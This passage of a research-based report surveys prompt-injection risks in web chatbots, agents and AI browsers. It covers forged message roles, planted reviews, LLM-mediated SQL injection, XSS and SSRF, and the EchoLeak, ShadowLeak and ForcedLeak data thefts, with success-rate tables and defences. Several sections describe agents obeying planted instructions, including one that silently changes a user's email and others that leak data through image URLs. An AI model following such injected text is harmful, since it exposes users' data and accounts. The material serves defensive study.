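Fifteen of the 17 plugins offer tools that collect a shop's own text and its customers' reviews without recording which is which. When Kaya and colleagues ran the plugins' scrapers on test pages, these 15 consistently picked up the third-party text. Some plugins scrape again at intervals, so a review posted today may enter the chatbot's stored material next week. At least one popular plugin can also copy the page a visitor is viewing directly into the chatbot's context.

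The researchers tested whether this happens on real sites, without planting any text themselves. They randomly chose 100 e-commerce sites with a working chatbot from the most widely used plugin. Of these, 41 let customers post reviews or comments, and 36 displayed them on product pages. The researchers asked each of the 36 chatbots about particular complaints in the reviews, and 13 answered with details they could only have got from the reviews.

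Those 13 sites are the basis for the study's estimate that about 13 percent of e-commerce sites expose their chatbots to third-party text. With a sample of 100, the true share for shops using this plugin could plausibly be anywhere from 8 to 21 percent. Kaya and colleagues think their method missed some cases, because they asked each chatbot at most five questions and several refused to discuss individual customers. Exposure means that someone who posts a review can add text to the model's input, not that anyone has attacked these shops.

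Only one of the 15 plugins then puts this text under the tool marker, where the instruction hierarchy gives it no authority. Three insert it as the user's words, four as the assistant's and seven as system text. In those seven, a customer's review can reach the model with the same authority as the shop's rule against promising discounts. Only two of the 15 plugins show the owner in the dashboard which passages the chatbot retrieved, so an owner who reads a strange answer usually can't trace it to a review.

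### Documents, search results and logs

Site owners can also upload documents, such as a list of common questions, or paste in text. This material is safer than a page with open comments because normally only the owner can add it, but someone else may have written it. A supplier's manual, for example, may contain anything the supplier put there. One plugin instead uses scraped content to train the model further through OpenAI's service. The text then has no role marker when the chatbot answers, because it has become part of what the model learned.

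A chatbot can disclose personal information from uploaded or scraped material without any injection. Kaya and colleagues found live chatbots that revealed email addresses and past exchanges with customer service. The chatbot plugins had no built-in way to filter out personal information.

A chatbot with a search tool also reads pages from outside the site. Anyone who can get a page into the search results can then put text into the model's input, even if they have never visited the site. Other routes, such as error logs, are harder for developers to foresee. *AI Engine*, the security company Wordfence's list of flaws in the WordPress plugin of that name, includes one from September 2026 in which outsiders' text got into the server's error log. The plugin's AI advisor for site administrators then read the log.

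### What happened when visitors' messages claimed higher authority

To measure how much these design choices matter, Kaya and colleagues built a simulated chatbot for Nalgene, a maker of water bottles, with text from 35 of its product pages. They ran it on 11 models:

- GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, the small version of each, and o4-mini, all from OpenAI
- Claude 3.5 Haiku, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude Sonnet 4 from Anthropic
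- Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro from Google

The researchers based the system prompts on those they had found on live sites. A loose prompt gave the chatbot the role of sales agent but set no firm limits on unrelated work. A strict prompt required it to refuse tasks outside its role. A third was equally strict and also explicitly banned programming.

In the direct attacks, the researchers tried to make the chatbot reveal its system prompt, write a short computer program, or misuse a tool that notifies staff through the messaging service Slack. The Slack attack required the chatbot to post a link of the attacker's choice in a channel that the whole company could see. The researchers put the instructions in either an ordinary user message or a forged assistant or system message, and ran each combination ten times per model.

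| Attacker's aim | System prompt | Ordinary user message | Forged assistant message | Forged system message (OpenAI models only) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reveal system prompt | Loose | 28% | 41% | 54% |
| | Strict | 0% | 38% | 60% |
| | Strict, coding banned | 1% | 42% | 60% |
| Write a program | Loose | 10% | 59% | 98% |
| | Strict | 0% | 38% | 62% |
| | Strict, coding banned | 0% | 15% | 24% |
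| Misuse the notification tool | Loose | 37% | 48% | 30% |
| | Strict | 38% | 67% | 40% |
| | Strict, coding banned | 37% | 71% | 60% |

Kaya and colleagues report that attacks requesting unauthorised tasks such as coding succeeded in 25 to 100 percent of cases when role boundaries were broken, and in 0 to 25 percent when they were intact. Overall, they found that forging the history made attacks three to eight times as effective. The averages in the table vary widely with the forged role and the system prompt. A forged assistant message, for example, succeeded only 15 percent of the time when the prompt banned coding. With intact boundaries, the coding attack succeeded in 11 of 110 runs under the loose prompt, and ten of those successes were against Gemini 2.0 Flash.

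Forgery works because the models' training against injection depends on the labels. By changing a request's label from user to system, an attacker can make the model treat a request it has learned to refuse as one it has learned to obey. Kaya and colleagues describe this as a shift away from the conditions under which the defence was trained. The model may be responding to the false label as its maker intended it to respond to a real one.

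Stricter system prompts helped block coding requests. The explicit ban reduced the success rate of forged system messages from 98 to 24 percent, and no coding request in an ordinary message succeeded against either strict prompt. The strict prompts also stopped nearly all ordinary requests for the system prompt, but they had no effect on requests made through forged system messages.

Stricter prompts did not reduce misuse of the notification tool, and the forged messages even worked more often with them. One likely reason is that sending notifications is part of the chatbot's job, so a rule against unrelated tasks doesn't cover it. The choice of model mattered far more. With ordinary user messages, all three Gemini models and Claude 3.5 Haiku misused the tool in every run, while the OpenAI models almost never did, so hardly any individual model was close to the overall average of about 37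 percent.

These figures come from one wording per aim, which the researchers picked from five candidates after trials on some of the models. Other wordings would give different rates. In a smaller experiment with two other types of wording, the forged messages again worked better, by a factor of up to about three.

### What happened when a planted review reached the model

In the indirect attack, an innocent user asked about a bottle, and a planted review contained instructions for the chatbot to search the web for Hydro Flask, a competing brand, and show the results. The researchers varied where the application placed the retrieved text and whether it wrapped the text in tags marking it as data. The table gives averages over the three system prompts, calculated from the study's results.

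| Where the application put the retrieved text | Success without tags | Success with tags |
|---|---|---|
| At the end of the system prompt | 36% | 32% |
| In a separate system message (OpenAI models only) | 29% | 5% |
| In an assistant message | 13% | 19% |
| In a user message | 35% | 29% |
| In a tool message | 9% | 8% |

The tool message was the safest place overall, but the remaining 8 or 9 percent is too high for a shop where thousands of visitors may ask about the same bottle. Tags helped OpenAI's models most. In assistant messages, tags made the results worse on average because the Gemini models followed the review more often with tags than without.

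When the review was added to the end of the system prompt, three of the less capable models (GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash) never followed its instructions. Claude Sonnet 4 followed them in 25 of 30 runs without tags, but in only one of 30 when the same review arrived in a tool message. For o4-mini, the numbers were 29 and zero. Kaya and colleagues suggest that more capable models are better at following extra instructions in a system prompt, including the attacker's. At least four plugins, including the two most popular, probably use this placement.

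All 11 models are now outdated, so the percentages are not reliable estimates for chatbots in late 2026. Newer models do much better in tests where the injection is in a web page or a tool result. It is less clear that they would do better here, because a model that follows its developer's instructions more faithfully may also be more likely to follow forged ones.

Websites have also lost some technical protection since Kaya and colleagues ran their tests. At that time, Anthropic's and Google's interfaces allowed only one system message, at the top, and plugins that tried to add another usually got an error. Anthropic's *Mid-conversation system messages* explains how developers can now add more during a conversation with Claude Opus 4.8. Later system messages take precedence over earlier ones. Anthropic warns developers not to put retrieved documents or web content in them, because this would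 give the text the authority of the application's operator. A plugin that forwards a conversation history without checking it could give a visitor's message the same authority.

### Disclosures, fixes and two defences

Kaya and colleagues reported the forged-history flaw to the makers of all eight affected plugins in October 2024. Four replied within three days. By December, the maker of the most widely used plugin had moved message handling to its own servers and introduced stricter prompt templates that ban coding. The maker of the second most popular plugin replied that some customers' workflows depend on modifying messages. That plugin now logs a warning when it detects a forgery but remains vulnerable.

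Based on April 2025 counts, the one full fix protected about 7,600 sites. The other seven plugins, for which the study reports no fix, were used on about 5,700 sites. The researchers also told the makers of the two most popular plugins about the risk from scraped reviews, but neither had acted by publication.

A plugin can block forged histories with ordinary web engineering. It can keep the conversation on its server or with the model's provider. If it has to use the browser's copy, it can sign each genuine message with a secret key that never leaves the server, then reject any message without a valid signature. It has to check every message in the history, as the Eurostar case shows.

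Scraped reviews are harder to deal with, because the plugin must first identify which parts of a page strangers wrote. Kaya and colleagues built a tool for this called UGCBuster (UGC stands for user-generated content), which relies on websites usually keeping reviews in their own section of a page's HTML. The tool groups text by its position in the HTML and uses a language model to look for signs such as usernames, dates and replies. The owner can then leave those sections out of the chatbot's material. On 30 pages from ten shops, the tool found the right sections with one false alarm, at a cost of about five cents a page. Without the reviews, however, the chatbot can no longer tell visitors what buyers reported, such as that two of them stayed dry in the rain.

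The researchers' other defence against tool misuse was to have a language model rewrite each tool's instructions to include explicit limits, such as allowing notifications only about preset topics and in a preset channel. When they repeated their experiments, attack success fell by 40 to 75 percent. These limits are still only text in the context, and the reviewers who accepted the paper noted that it was unclear how well either defence would withstand attackers who adapt to it.

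## How model output triggers older web vulnerabilities

The defences described so far try to influence what the model writes. A developer can also control what other software does with the model's text. In the web shop, the order lookup passes text from the model to a database, and the chat window passes the model's reply to the visitor's browser. Security engineers call the database and the browser sinks, meaning components that can do harm if they treat untrusted text as a command.

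Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian (2026), in *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation*, call attacks that reach a sink through a language model "LLM-mediated web attacks". An attacker's text influences the model as it writes a database query, web address, markup or tool argument, which the sink uses without adequate checks. The flaw is usually in the sink and would exist without the model. The model, acting as a confused deputy, gives outsiders a new way to reach it.

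*Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (2026) interprets prompt injection itself as a modern form of the older injection flaws. The comparison fits the sink (the component that receives the model's output) better than the model, because developers can fix most sinks with remedies they have used for years, while the model has no equivalent of the parameterised query.

Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian cover eight types of attack. They call five "documented" because earlier research or a public report describes the exploit. They constructed the other three by analogy.

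| Older vulnerability | What goes wrong in the sink | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| SQL injection | The database runs a harmful query | Documented |
| Cross-site scripting | The browser runs a script contained in a reply | Documented |
| Missing ownership check | The server returns another customer's record | Documented |
| Command injection | The server runs an extra system command | Documented |
| Template injection | The page-building software runs text as code | Documented |
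| Cross-site request forgery | The assistant's memory accepts a request the user never meant to send | Constructed |
| XML external entity injection | The software reading an XML file opens other files or addresses that the file names | Constructed |
| Server-side request forgery | The server fetches an address that outsiders cannot reach | Constructed, then tested |

Developers can easily fix the XML flaw by turning off the feature that loads outside files. The fix works no matter what the model copies into the document.

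### Database queries written by a model

Some chatbots have the model write the whole database query so that visitors can ask questions no programmer anticipated. *From Prompt Injections to SQL Injection Attacks* (Pedro, Carreira and colleagues, 2023) was the first study of the risks. It used LangChain, a popular framework for connecting models to other software. LangChain put the visitor's question into a prompt with a description of the database, and the model wrote a query. LangChain then ran the query and added the results to the prompt, and the model wrote an answer.

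The researchers built a test site for job advertisements and gave its chatbot permission to read and change the entire database. With LangChain's default prompt, GPT-3.5 wrote whatever query a visitor asked for, including queries that deleted a table or listed every user's details. Visitors could make these requests in plain English, without knowing SQL.

Pedro and colleagues then added rules to the prompt that banned changes to the database and access to other users' data. The rules stopped simple attempts, but the researchers found a wording that defeated each rule in all 30 repetitions.

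They also planted instructions in job advertisements. One advertisement made the chatbot tell other users that there were no jobs. This worked every time on a chatbot limited to one query per question, and 60 percent of the time on an agent that could run several. Another made the agent change a user's email address, which could let the attacker take over the account, and then answer the original question without mentioning the change. Of the five models that could run the agent reliably, only GPT-4 resisted this attack completely.

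All these models are obsolete. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian tested similar techniques on newer models in 2026 without success, though they did not try to refine the wording.

Parameterised queries, the usual remedy for SQL injection, only partly apply here. *LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling*, published by the web security organisation OWASP, recommends them for all database operations that involve model output. They work if the model supplies only a value, such as an order number. But as Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian point out, if the model writes the query itself, the attacker can influence the part that a parameterised query is supposed to fix in advance.

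Pedro and colleagues tested four other defences on a bookshop application with about two million reviews:

- A read-only database account blocked every unauthorised change, whatever query the model wrote. It did not stop the chatbot from reading other people's data.
- A small program rewrote each query so that it could see only the current user's rows in sensitive tables. This took about two milliseconds.
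- The application put the user's own data into the prompt in advance, so the chatbot had no need to look it up. Large amounts of data make this expensive.
- A second model checked the query results for planted instructions before the first model read them. It added about 0.4 seconds per question, and an attacker might be able to trick it too.

Together, the four defences stopped all seven of the study's attacks. Only the second model stopped the attack in which planted text made the chatbot give a false answer. That attack used a legitimate query, so the database had nothing to block.

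### Scripts in the chat window

In cross-site scripting, an attacker gets a script into a web page that someone else opens. The victim's browser treats the script as part of the site, so the script can often read private information or take actions through the victim's account.

Embrace The Red's *DeepSeek AI*, a 2024 post by the security researcher Johann Rehberger, documents an example. Rehberger asked DeepSeek's chatbot for a list of the strings that testers use to find this flaw, and the chat page ran one of them instead of displaying it. This alone let him attack only his own account. But DeepSeek also let people upload documents for analysis, and instructions hidden in a stranger's document could make the model write a script into the chat of anyone who uploaded it.

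The script could read the token DeepSeek used to identify a logged-in user, and an attacker needed only that token to take over the account. Rehberger's demonstration displayed the token on screen but did not send it anywhere. DeepSeek fixed the flaw a day after exchanging messages with him.

The standard remedy is output encoding. Before displaying a reply, the page replaces characters that have special meaning in HTML with codes that make the browser show them as plain text. If a shop wants its chatbot to use links or bold type, it can instead run each reply through a sanitiser, which keeps permitted HTML and removes the rest. OWASP also recommends a content security policy, a set of rules the site sends to the browser about which scripts may run.

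A site has to do this every time it displays model output. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian note that an application might save a reply as a support ticket or report and show it to someone else later. A script in the shop's chat could then run in an employee's browser, even if the chat window displayed it safely.

### Records that belong to someone else

Some servers return any record whose number they receive, without checking whether the requester is allowed to see it. Security specialists call this flaw an insecure direct object reference. An attacker might exploit it on an ordinary site by changing a number in the page's address, but can simply ask for the record if the site has a chatbot that retrieves records from such a server.

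Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian cite a November 2025 report by Sumit Shah about a shop's public chatbot. Shah gave it order numbers, and it passed them to a lookup function that did not check who was asking. The chatbot revealed other customers' email and delivery addresses, sometimes for several orders at once. Because the site did not limit the number of requests and the order numbers followed a predictable pattern, an attacker could have worked through them systematically.

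The remedy is for the server to take the customer's identity from the login session, never from text the model writes, and to search only that customer's orders. A rule in the system prompt is a poor substitute. Pedro and colleagues gave their model the current user's ID and told it to return nobody else's data, but an attacker could get around this by claiming to be another user.

A missing ownership check can also make other flaws more serious. *From Prompt to Pwned* (2026), by the security company Quarkslab, describes an authorised attack on a customer's live system, which the company recreated as a fictional medical assistant to protect the customer. The testers got the model to include a script in a reply, and the chat page ran it. At first this affected only their own conversation, but every conversation had a predictable web address, and the server showed the conversation to any logged-in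 user who opened the link. The script could also read the cookie that kept users logged in, because the developers had not used the setting that hides cookies from scripts.

If an administrator opened the link, the testers could take over the administrator's account and, with it, the whole platform. Quarkslab mainly recommended validating and encoding every reply from the model. It also advised the customer to add an ownership check and a strict content security policy. Any of these measures might have stopped the attack, and none of them depends on the model refusing a malicious request.

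### Commands and templates

Command injection occurs when a program builds an operating system command from untrusted text, and the text adds a second command. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian describe a case that the security company Snyk documented in 2025, involving a tool that let models manage Amazon cloud services. The tool usually ran on a developer's computer, where an outsider could not reach it directly, but an attacker could put instructions in a file in a code project. When a developer asked a coding assistant to read the file and then do a routine cloud task, the model could add the attacker's command to its tool call.

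A safer tool starts one specific program directly and passes it the model's text as separate arguments. This avoids the command interpreter, which would look for further commands in the text. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) studies an additional defence in the tool descriptions given to the model. This defence depends on the model's behaviour, so it can complement a check in the tool but not replace it.

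Model output can also cause template injection. Websites use template engines to fill in the gaps in a prewritten page, such as a customer's name, and many engines can also run small pieces of code in the template. *Make Agent Defeat Agent* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) documents a case in which an application gave the model's reply to the engine as the template itself. An attacker who got the model to write template code could run commands on the server. The remedy is to keep the template fixed and insert the reply as a value.

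An application can still be vulnerable if its check at the sink is weak. *TaintP2X* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a component for the image-generation program ComfyUI that ran code written by a model after checking it against a list of forbidden functions. The list was incomplete, which let the researchers create a file on the host computer. They recommend allowing only a short list of safe operations, or running the code in an isolated environment.

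### A forged request that changes an assistant's memory

In cross-site request forgery, a malicious page makes a visitor's browser send a request to another site where the visitor is logged in. The browser may attach the login cookie automatically, so the other site can treat the request as if the visitor had meant to send it. Attackers have traditionally used this to change account settings or make payments.

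Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian built a version that targets an AI assistant's memory, where the assistant keeps facts and preferences for later conversations. For example, the forged request can store a false payment address. Nothing visible happens until the user asks for payment details, perhaps days later, and the assistant retrieves the address as though the user had approved it. The forged request does not pass through the model, and if the stored text is a false fact rather than an instruction, the attack poisons the memory without any prompt injection.

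The browser-security company LayerX reported in October 2025 that it had found a flaw of this kind in ChatGPT, so the constructed scenario may be less hypothetical than it appears. In LayerX's demonstration, instructions planted in ChatGPT's memory led it to add code from an attacker's server to a program the user had requested. The memory was tied to the account, so the instructions carried over to the user's other browsers and devices. LayerX notes that ChatGPT sometimes warned the user or blocked the attempt. The company reported the flaw to OpenAI and withheld the technical details, which protects users but makes the claim hard to check.

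The older part of the attack has well-known remedies. A site can require an unpredictable code that only its own pages contain, check which site a request came from, and restrict when browsers send its cookies. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian also recommend asking users to confirm important changes to the memory, recording where each entry came from, and treating entries as untrusted when the model reads them.

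### The TicketOracle experiment

Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian tested server-side request forgery, in which an attacker gets a server to fetch an address the attacker can't reach. This is dangerous because some internal services trust any request from the same machine or network.

The researchers built TicketOracle, a mock concert site with an assistant that answers questions about events and ticket prices. The model has one tool, which takes a full web address, fetches it and returns the beginning of the response. They deliberately left out any code to check the address. The same server runs an administrative service that can list users and delete users or events. The assistant's tool can connect to this service, although outsiders can't.

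The imagined attacker has no password and can only chat with the assistant or post text about an event. But the attacker can guess the usual names of administrative pages and knows that the assistant can fetch addresses. In every scenario, the attacker supplies the complete address, so the model only has to pass it on.

In the four direct scenarios, the attacker uses the chat window to:

- find out whether a particular service is running on the server
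- read private user records
- make an unauthorised change, such as deleting a user
- make the same kind of change through a page that returns an empty response

In the indirect scenario, the attacker plants a review containing an instruction to fetch an internal address. When another user later asks about the concert, the assistant reads the review and follows the instruction.

Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian tested seven models in April 2026, with ten trials per scenario. For the empty-response scenario, they checked the server's log to see whether the request had arrived. In the other scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the assistant fetched the address and reported the result. If the assistant deleted a user without saying so, the trial counted as a failure, so the success rates for unauthorised changes may be too low.

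The researchers used two system prompts. The loose one set no limits on addresses. The strict one listed the permitted address patterns and events and told the model to refuse everything else. The table shows the number of successful attacks out of ten. It omits direct attacks under the strict prompt because they all failed on every model.

| Model | Find a service | Read records | Change data | Change data, empty response | Planted review, loose prompt | Planted review, strict prompt |
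|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 6 | 10 |
| Qwen3 Coder 480B | 9 | 10 | 10 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-oss 120B | 3 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 0 | 7 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With the loose prompt, just over half of the 280 direct attempts succeeded. All of them failed against GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, and all of them succeeded against Llama 3.3. A model's resistance in one scenario did not reliably predict its resistance in another. GPT-oss never revealed the user records, but it made the unauthorised change every time. Qwen3 Coder and DeepSeek R1 followed most direct requests but never followed the instructions in the planted review.

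The strict prompt's perfect record against direct attacks overstates the protection it offers. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian write that the list of permitted addresses catches a forbidden address before the model's reasoning can act on it. But the list was part of the prompt, so the model itself had to apply it. The planted review exploited this by falsely stating that the list now included the internal address, and Llama 3.3 accepted this claim in all ten trials. The paper doesn't report adapting the direct attacks in a similar way.

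Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian also conclude that the strict prompt made the attack on Llama 3.3 more effective, since successes rose from six to ten. The experiment can't establish this, because they changed both the review text and the system prompt. The new text may have been more persuasive. For the same reason, the fall from five successes to zero for GPT-oss is weak evidence that the strict prompt protected it.

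The ten trials in each cell also took place in a single conversation, so the model could see its earlier answers. Claude Opus 4.6 explained its first refusals at length, but by the end its replies were almost a single word. A model that has refused nine times may be more likely to refuse a tenth, so a score of zero out of ten is less informative than it would be from ten separate conversations. Even with separate conversations, a model that complied a quarter of the time would have about a 6 percent chance of scoring zero.

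### What TicketOracle can show about real sites

The TicketOracle experiment measures how much protection the model provides when a site has no other defenses. With the same site and the same loose prompt, that protection ranged from none to complete, depending on the model. An owner who switches to a cheaper model could therefore lose most of the site's protection without changing its code. TicketOracle was vulnerable by design, so the experiment doesn't show how many real sites have the same flaw.

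A few ordinary changes would have stopped the attacks in the table even if the model followed every instruction, making the choice of model much less important. Because the assistant only needs to name a concert, the server can build the address itself from a list of known events. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian also recommend blocking the assistant's server from contacting internal addresses it does not need and requiring a login for administrative pages.

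Some developers leave such protections out. *TaintP2X* lists two publicly known request-forgery flaws that attackers could reach through a model, one in LangChain and one in an application called Quivr. It also reports a scan of 4,772 fairly popular open-source projects that use language models and contain sensitive functions. The scan found 101 suspicious paths from a model's output to a sink, in 75 projects. Seventy-four paths led to code or command execution, 15 to files, nine to request forgery, two to email and one to a database.

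These 75 projects make up only 1.6 percent of the total, and some of the paths may be harmless. In an evaluation of the complete tool, 36 of 114 flagged paths were false alarms. The researchers reported 40 problems to developers, who had confirmed seven and fixed five by publication. In a separate test, the tool missed 8 of 35 known flaws.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues found a much higher rate among 20 popular open-source agents with web interfaces. They discovered 34 exploitable flaws in 14 of the agents. The sample was small and the agents often run code or handle data, so the rate does not apply to a typical shop's chatbot. For 20 of the 34 flaws, the researchers needed no special technique to overcome the model's resistance.

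OWASP calls the underlying mistake "improper output handling". It ranked fifth on OWASP's 2025 list of risks for applications built on language models. Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10* reports that it is tenth in the 2026 edition, and SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* reports that prompt injection remains first.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues observed that agent developers often rely on instructions to the model even where a check in the code would work. For example, the prompt for TaskWeaver, an agent that Microsoft maintains, included an instruction to reject requests that might pose a security risk. The researchers also examined a random sample of 83 calls to sensitive functions that their tool had classed as not vulnerable. In 78, users had no control over the text passed to the function. In another four, the developers had written strict and effective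 checks, such as accepting only whole numbers. The tool had missed a real flaw in the remaining call, because the agent stored the attacker's text and passed it to the function only in a later message.

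## Data theft and unwanted actions in assistants and AI browsers

Many assistants can read their user's email, open files and visit websites. Even when each of these functions works as its developer intended, an injected instruction can make the assistant combine them to steal data.

### Three conditions for data theft

In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) names three conditions that together make data theft possible. The system has access to private data, it reads content that an attacker could have written, and it can send information to the outside world.

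The easiest condition to overlook is a way to send data out. Email is an obvious one, but displaying an image can also leak data. The browser fetches the image from whatever address the model wrote, and that address can contain other text, such as a customer's name. Whoever runs the server can read the name in the request. A link works the same way if the user clicks it. A tool that fetches web pages, like the one behind the server-side request forgery in TicketOracle, can also send data out.

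The web shop's chatbot already meets two of the conditions, because it reads strangers' reviews and can look up the logged-in customer's name and delivery address. Suppose the chat window also displays images from any website. A planted review could then make the chatbot look up the order of any customer who asks about the rain jacket and put the delivery address into an image URL. The lookup function's ownership check would not stop this, because the request comes from the customer's own session.

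The shop can block this theft by removing any one of the conditions. If it disconnects the order lookup, the only private data the chatbot can leak is what the customer types into the chat, but customers have to check their orders on another page. If it leaves out the reviews, the attacker can no longer get text into the context, but the chatbot can't pass on buyers' experiences. If the chat window shows only plain text, the chatbot may still follow the review's instructions and write out the address, but only the customer will see it.

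Blocking the route by which stolen data leaves usually disrupts users the least, and Willison observes that vendors have mostly chosen this fix. His list of products in which researchers demonstrated such thefts has 14 entries from April 2023 to February 2025, including ChatGPT, Google Bard and Slack, and he adds three more from the weeks before his post. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes a flaw that researchers found in Microsoft 365 Copilot in February 2024. An email made the assistant search the user's inbox and prepare a link containing what it found, and the theft succeeded only if the user clicked the link. Microsoft fixed the flaw that July. Amazon dealt with a similar problem in its Q assistant for businesses by no longer displaying links.

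A vendor can only do this for its own product. People who connect tools from several sources to one model may create all three conditions without noticing, and sometimes a single connector is enough. Willison gives the example of GitHub's official connector, which could read private code, publish changes where outsiders could see them, and read public bug reports, which anyone can write.

Willison wrote in 2025 that an attacker could "easily" exploit such a combination. That overstates how easy it is to attack the best models of late 2026, which resist most known injections. His argument for avoiding the combination still applies, because it is based on how much an attacker gains from a single success.

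### EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot

In January 2025, the security startup Aim Security told Microsoft about another flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, one that required no click. Copilot is built into Word, Outlook, Teams and other Office programs, and can read the emails and files that the user can read. Aim had spent about three months studying Copilot, according to Goldman (2025) in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*. Aim named the flaw EchoLeak, and it is listed in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities as CVE-2025-32711.

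SecurityWeek's *‘EchoLeak’ AI Attack Enabled Theft of Sensitive Data via Microsoft 365 Copilot* describes an attack that began with an email from outside the victim's company. The email mentioned a common workplace topic, such as leave of absence. When an employee later asked Copilot about that topic, Copilot retrieved the email and followed the instructions in it. Copilot's reply included an image address that contained private information, and the employee's program requested the image automatically. The attack put emails, spreadsheets and earlier chats at risk. It also got past several safeguards, including a detector for injected instructions.

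People call EchoLeak a "zero-click" attack because the employee did not have to open the email or click anything, although the attack worked only if the employee asked Copilot a relevant question.

Microsoft attempted a fix in April and found related problems in May. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, date the full fix to May, a few weeks before Microsoft and Aim disclosed the flaw on 11 June. Microsoft applied the fix on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. Reddy and Gujral write that Copilot now strips embedded images and some links from outside content. Microsoft also reportedly gave customers a way to exclude external messages from Copilot's sources in some situations. These changes restrict both the routes by which data can leave and the untrusted content Copilot can read.

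*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that Microsoft rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5. Both scores describe what an attacker could have done. According to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*, Microsoft said that nobody had exploited the flaw. Microsoft is in the best position to know, but it also has an interest in reporting no exploitation. GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) includes an assessment by the US cybersecurity agency CISA that lists exploitation as "none", but CISA made that entry only three days after the announcement, so it adds little to Microsoft's statement.

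Researchers had been demonstrating data theft through prompt injection on commercial products since 2023, before EchoLeak. EchoLeak was also a demonstration, and it has no known victims. Reddy and Gujral therefore go too far when they call it the first known case in which someone used prompt injection to take data from an AI system in real use.

Researchers soon demonstrated a related attack, ShadowLeak, against ChatGPT's Deep Research agent connected to a user's Gmail account. An email with hidden instructions made the agent search the inbox and visit a web address containing what it found. The request came from OpenAI's servers rather than the user's computer, so an employer monitoring its own machines might not have seen it. *Compositional Threat Analysis* reports that OpenAI learned of the flaw in June 2025 and fixed it in early August. The paper adds that this case, like the previous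 one, was not evidence of attacks on real users.

In a 2026 notice, Microsoft describes another Copilot flaw, CVE-2026-42824, that let outsiders obtain information from Copilot over a network. Microsoft says it has fully fixed the flaw.

### ForcedLeak in Salesforce Agentforce

When Aim announced EchoLeak, its cofounder Adir Gruss told Goldman that similar attacks might work on other platforms, such as Salesforce's Agentforce. The following month, another company, Noma Security, found one that worked on Agentforce.

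Many companies keep records of customers and potential buyers in Salesforce. Its Web-to-Lead feature lets them put a form on their public website for people who want to hear from the sales team, and Agentforce provides agents that work with the resulting records. According to The Hacker News (2025), Noma's researchers put instructions in the form's description field. When an employee asked the agent to process new enquiries, it carried out both the researchers' instructions and the employee's request. It looked up customer records and sent data out in a request for an image.

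Salesforce had a list of trusted domains that was supposed to prevent this, but one domain on the list had expired and anyone could buy it for as little as $5. An attacker who bought it could have had the data sent there. SecurityWeek's *Salesforce AI Hack Enabled CRM Data Theft* reports that Noma demonstrated the attack by having the agent collect email addresses. Neither article mentions a theft from a real company.

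Noma reported the flaw on 28 July 2025. According to ThaiCERT's *ForcedLeak Vulnerability in Salesforce Agentforce Risks CRM Data Exposure via Prompt Injection*, Salesforce regained control of the domain and began enforcing a list of trusted addresses for its agents' output on 8 September. The flaw became public on 25 September. In an alert quoted by The Hacker News, Salesforce called the list a "crucial defense-in-depth control" against data escaping after a successful injection. The list blocks this escape route even if the model doesn't recognise the attack, but someone has to keep it up to date.

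The OECD's *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks in Microsoft and Salesforce AI* (2026) is an AI-written entry in an incident monitor. It says Capsule Security found flaws in Agentforce and Microsoft's Copilot Studio that could also expose company data through public forms. Both vendors released fixes. Despite its title, the entry describes researchers' findings and reports no leak that harmed anyone.

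### The same-origin policy

An AI browser has a built-in agent that can read pages and act on them. It can meet all three conditions as soon as its user logs in to a bank or an email account, because the login gives the agent access to private data, any page may contain text from an attacker, and submitting a form sends data out.

Ordinary browsers keep websites apart with the same-origin policy, introduced in 1995, which stops a page from one origin from reading or changing content from another. An origin is the combination of protocol, domain name and port in a web address, so it usually corresponds to one website. If someone has a bank's page open in one tab and a malicious page in another, code on the malicious page cannot read the balance or steal the cookie that keeps the customer logged in. The policy also applies when one page displays another in a frame, as many pages do with advertisements.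 Sites can agree to share data, but the browser blocks this by default.

The same-origin policy restricts code on web pages, but the person using the browser can still copy an account number from one tab and paste it into another. An agent that can do the same can also move data between sites, and text injected on one site may influence what data it moves.

In 2025, researchers at the browser company Brave hid instructions in a web page and asked Comet, a competing browser from Perplexity, to summarise it. Comet followed the instructions and took actions on other sites, such as fetching a one-time password from the user's email (*Building Browser Agents*, 2025).

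### The University of Washington study

Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026) of the University of Washington studied the problem more systematically in *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*. They assumed that some injections would succeed and asked what the rest of the browser would then prevent. In late January and early February 2026, they tested the latest versions of seven browsers on a Mac, using their own accounts and test pages.

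The pages contained simple facts about an imaginary person, Alice. The outer page said that she liked cats, and an embedded page from another site said that she liked horses. The researchers asked each agent which animals Alice liked. If the answer included horses, the agent had read across the boundary between the two sites. The researchers ran similar tests with open tabs, hidden text, passwords and chat history.

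They also tested whether each agent would type text into a page, first at the user's request and then on the page's instructions. The second test was much easier for an attacker than a real injection, because the user had asked the agent to do whatever the page specified. The table shows the main results.

| Browser | Reads an embedded page from another site | Reads another site's open tab | Types when the user asks | Types when the page instructs |
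|---|---|---|---|---|
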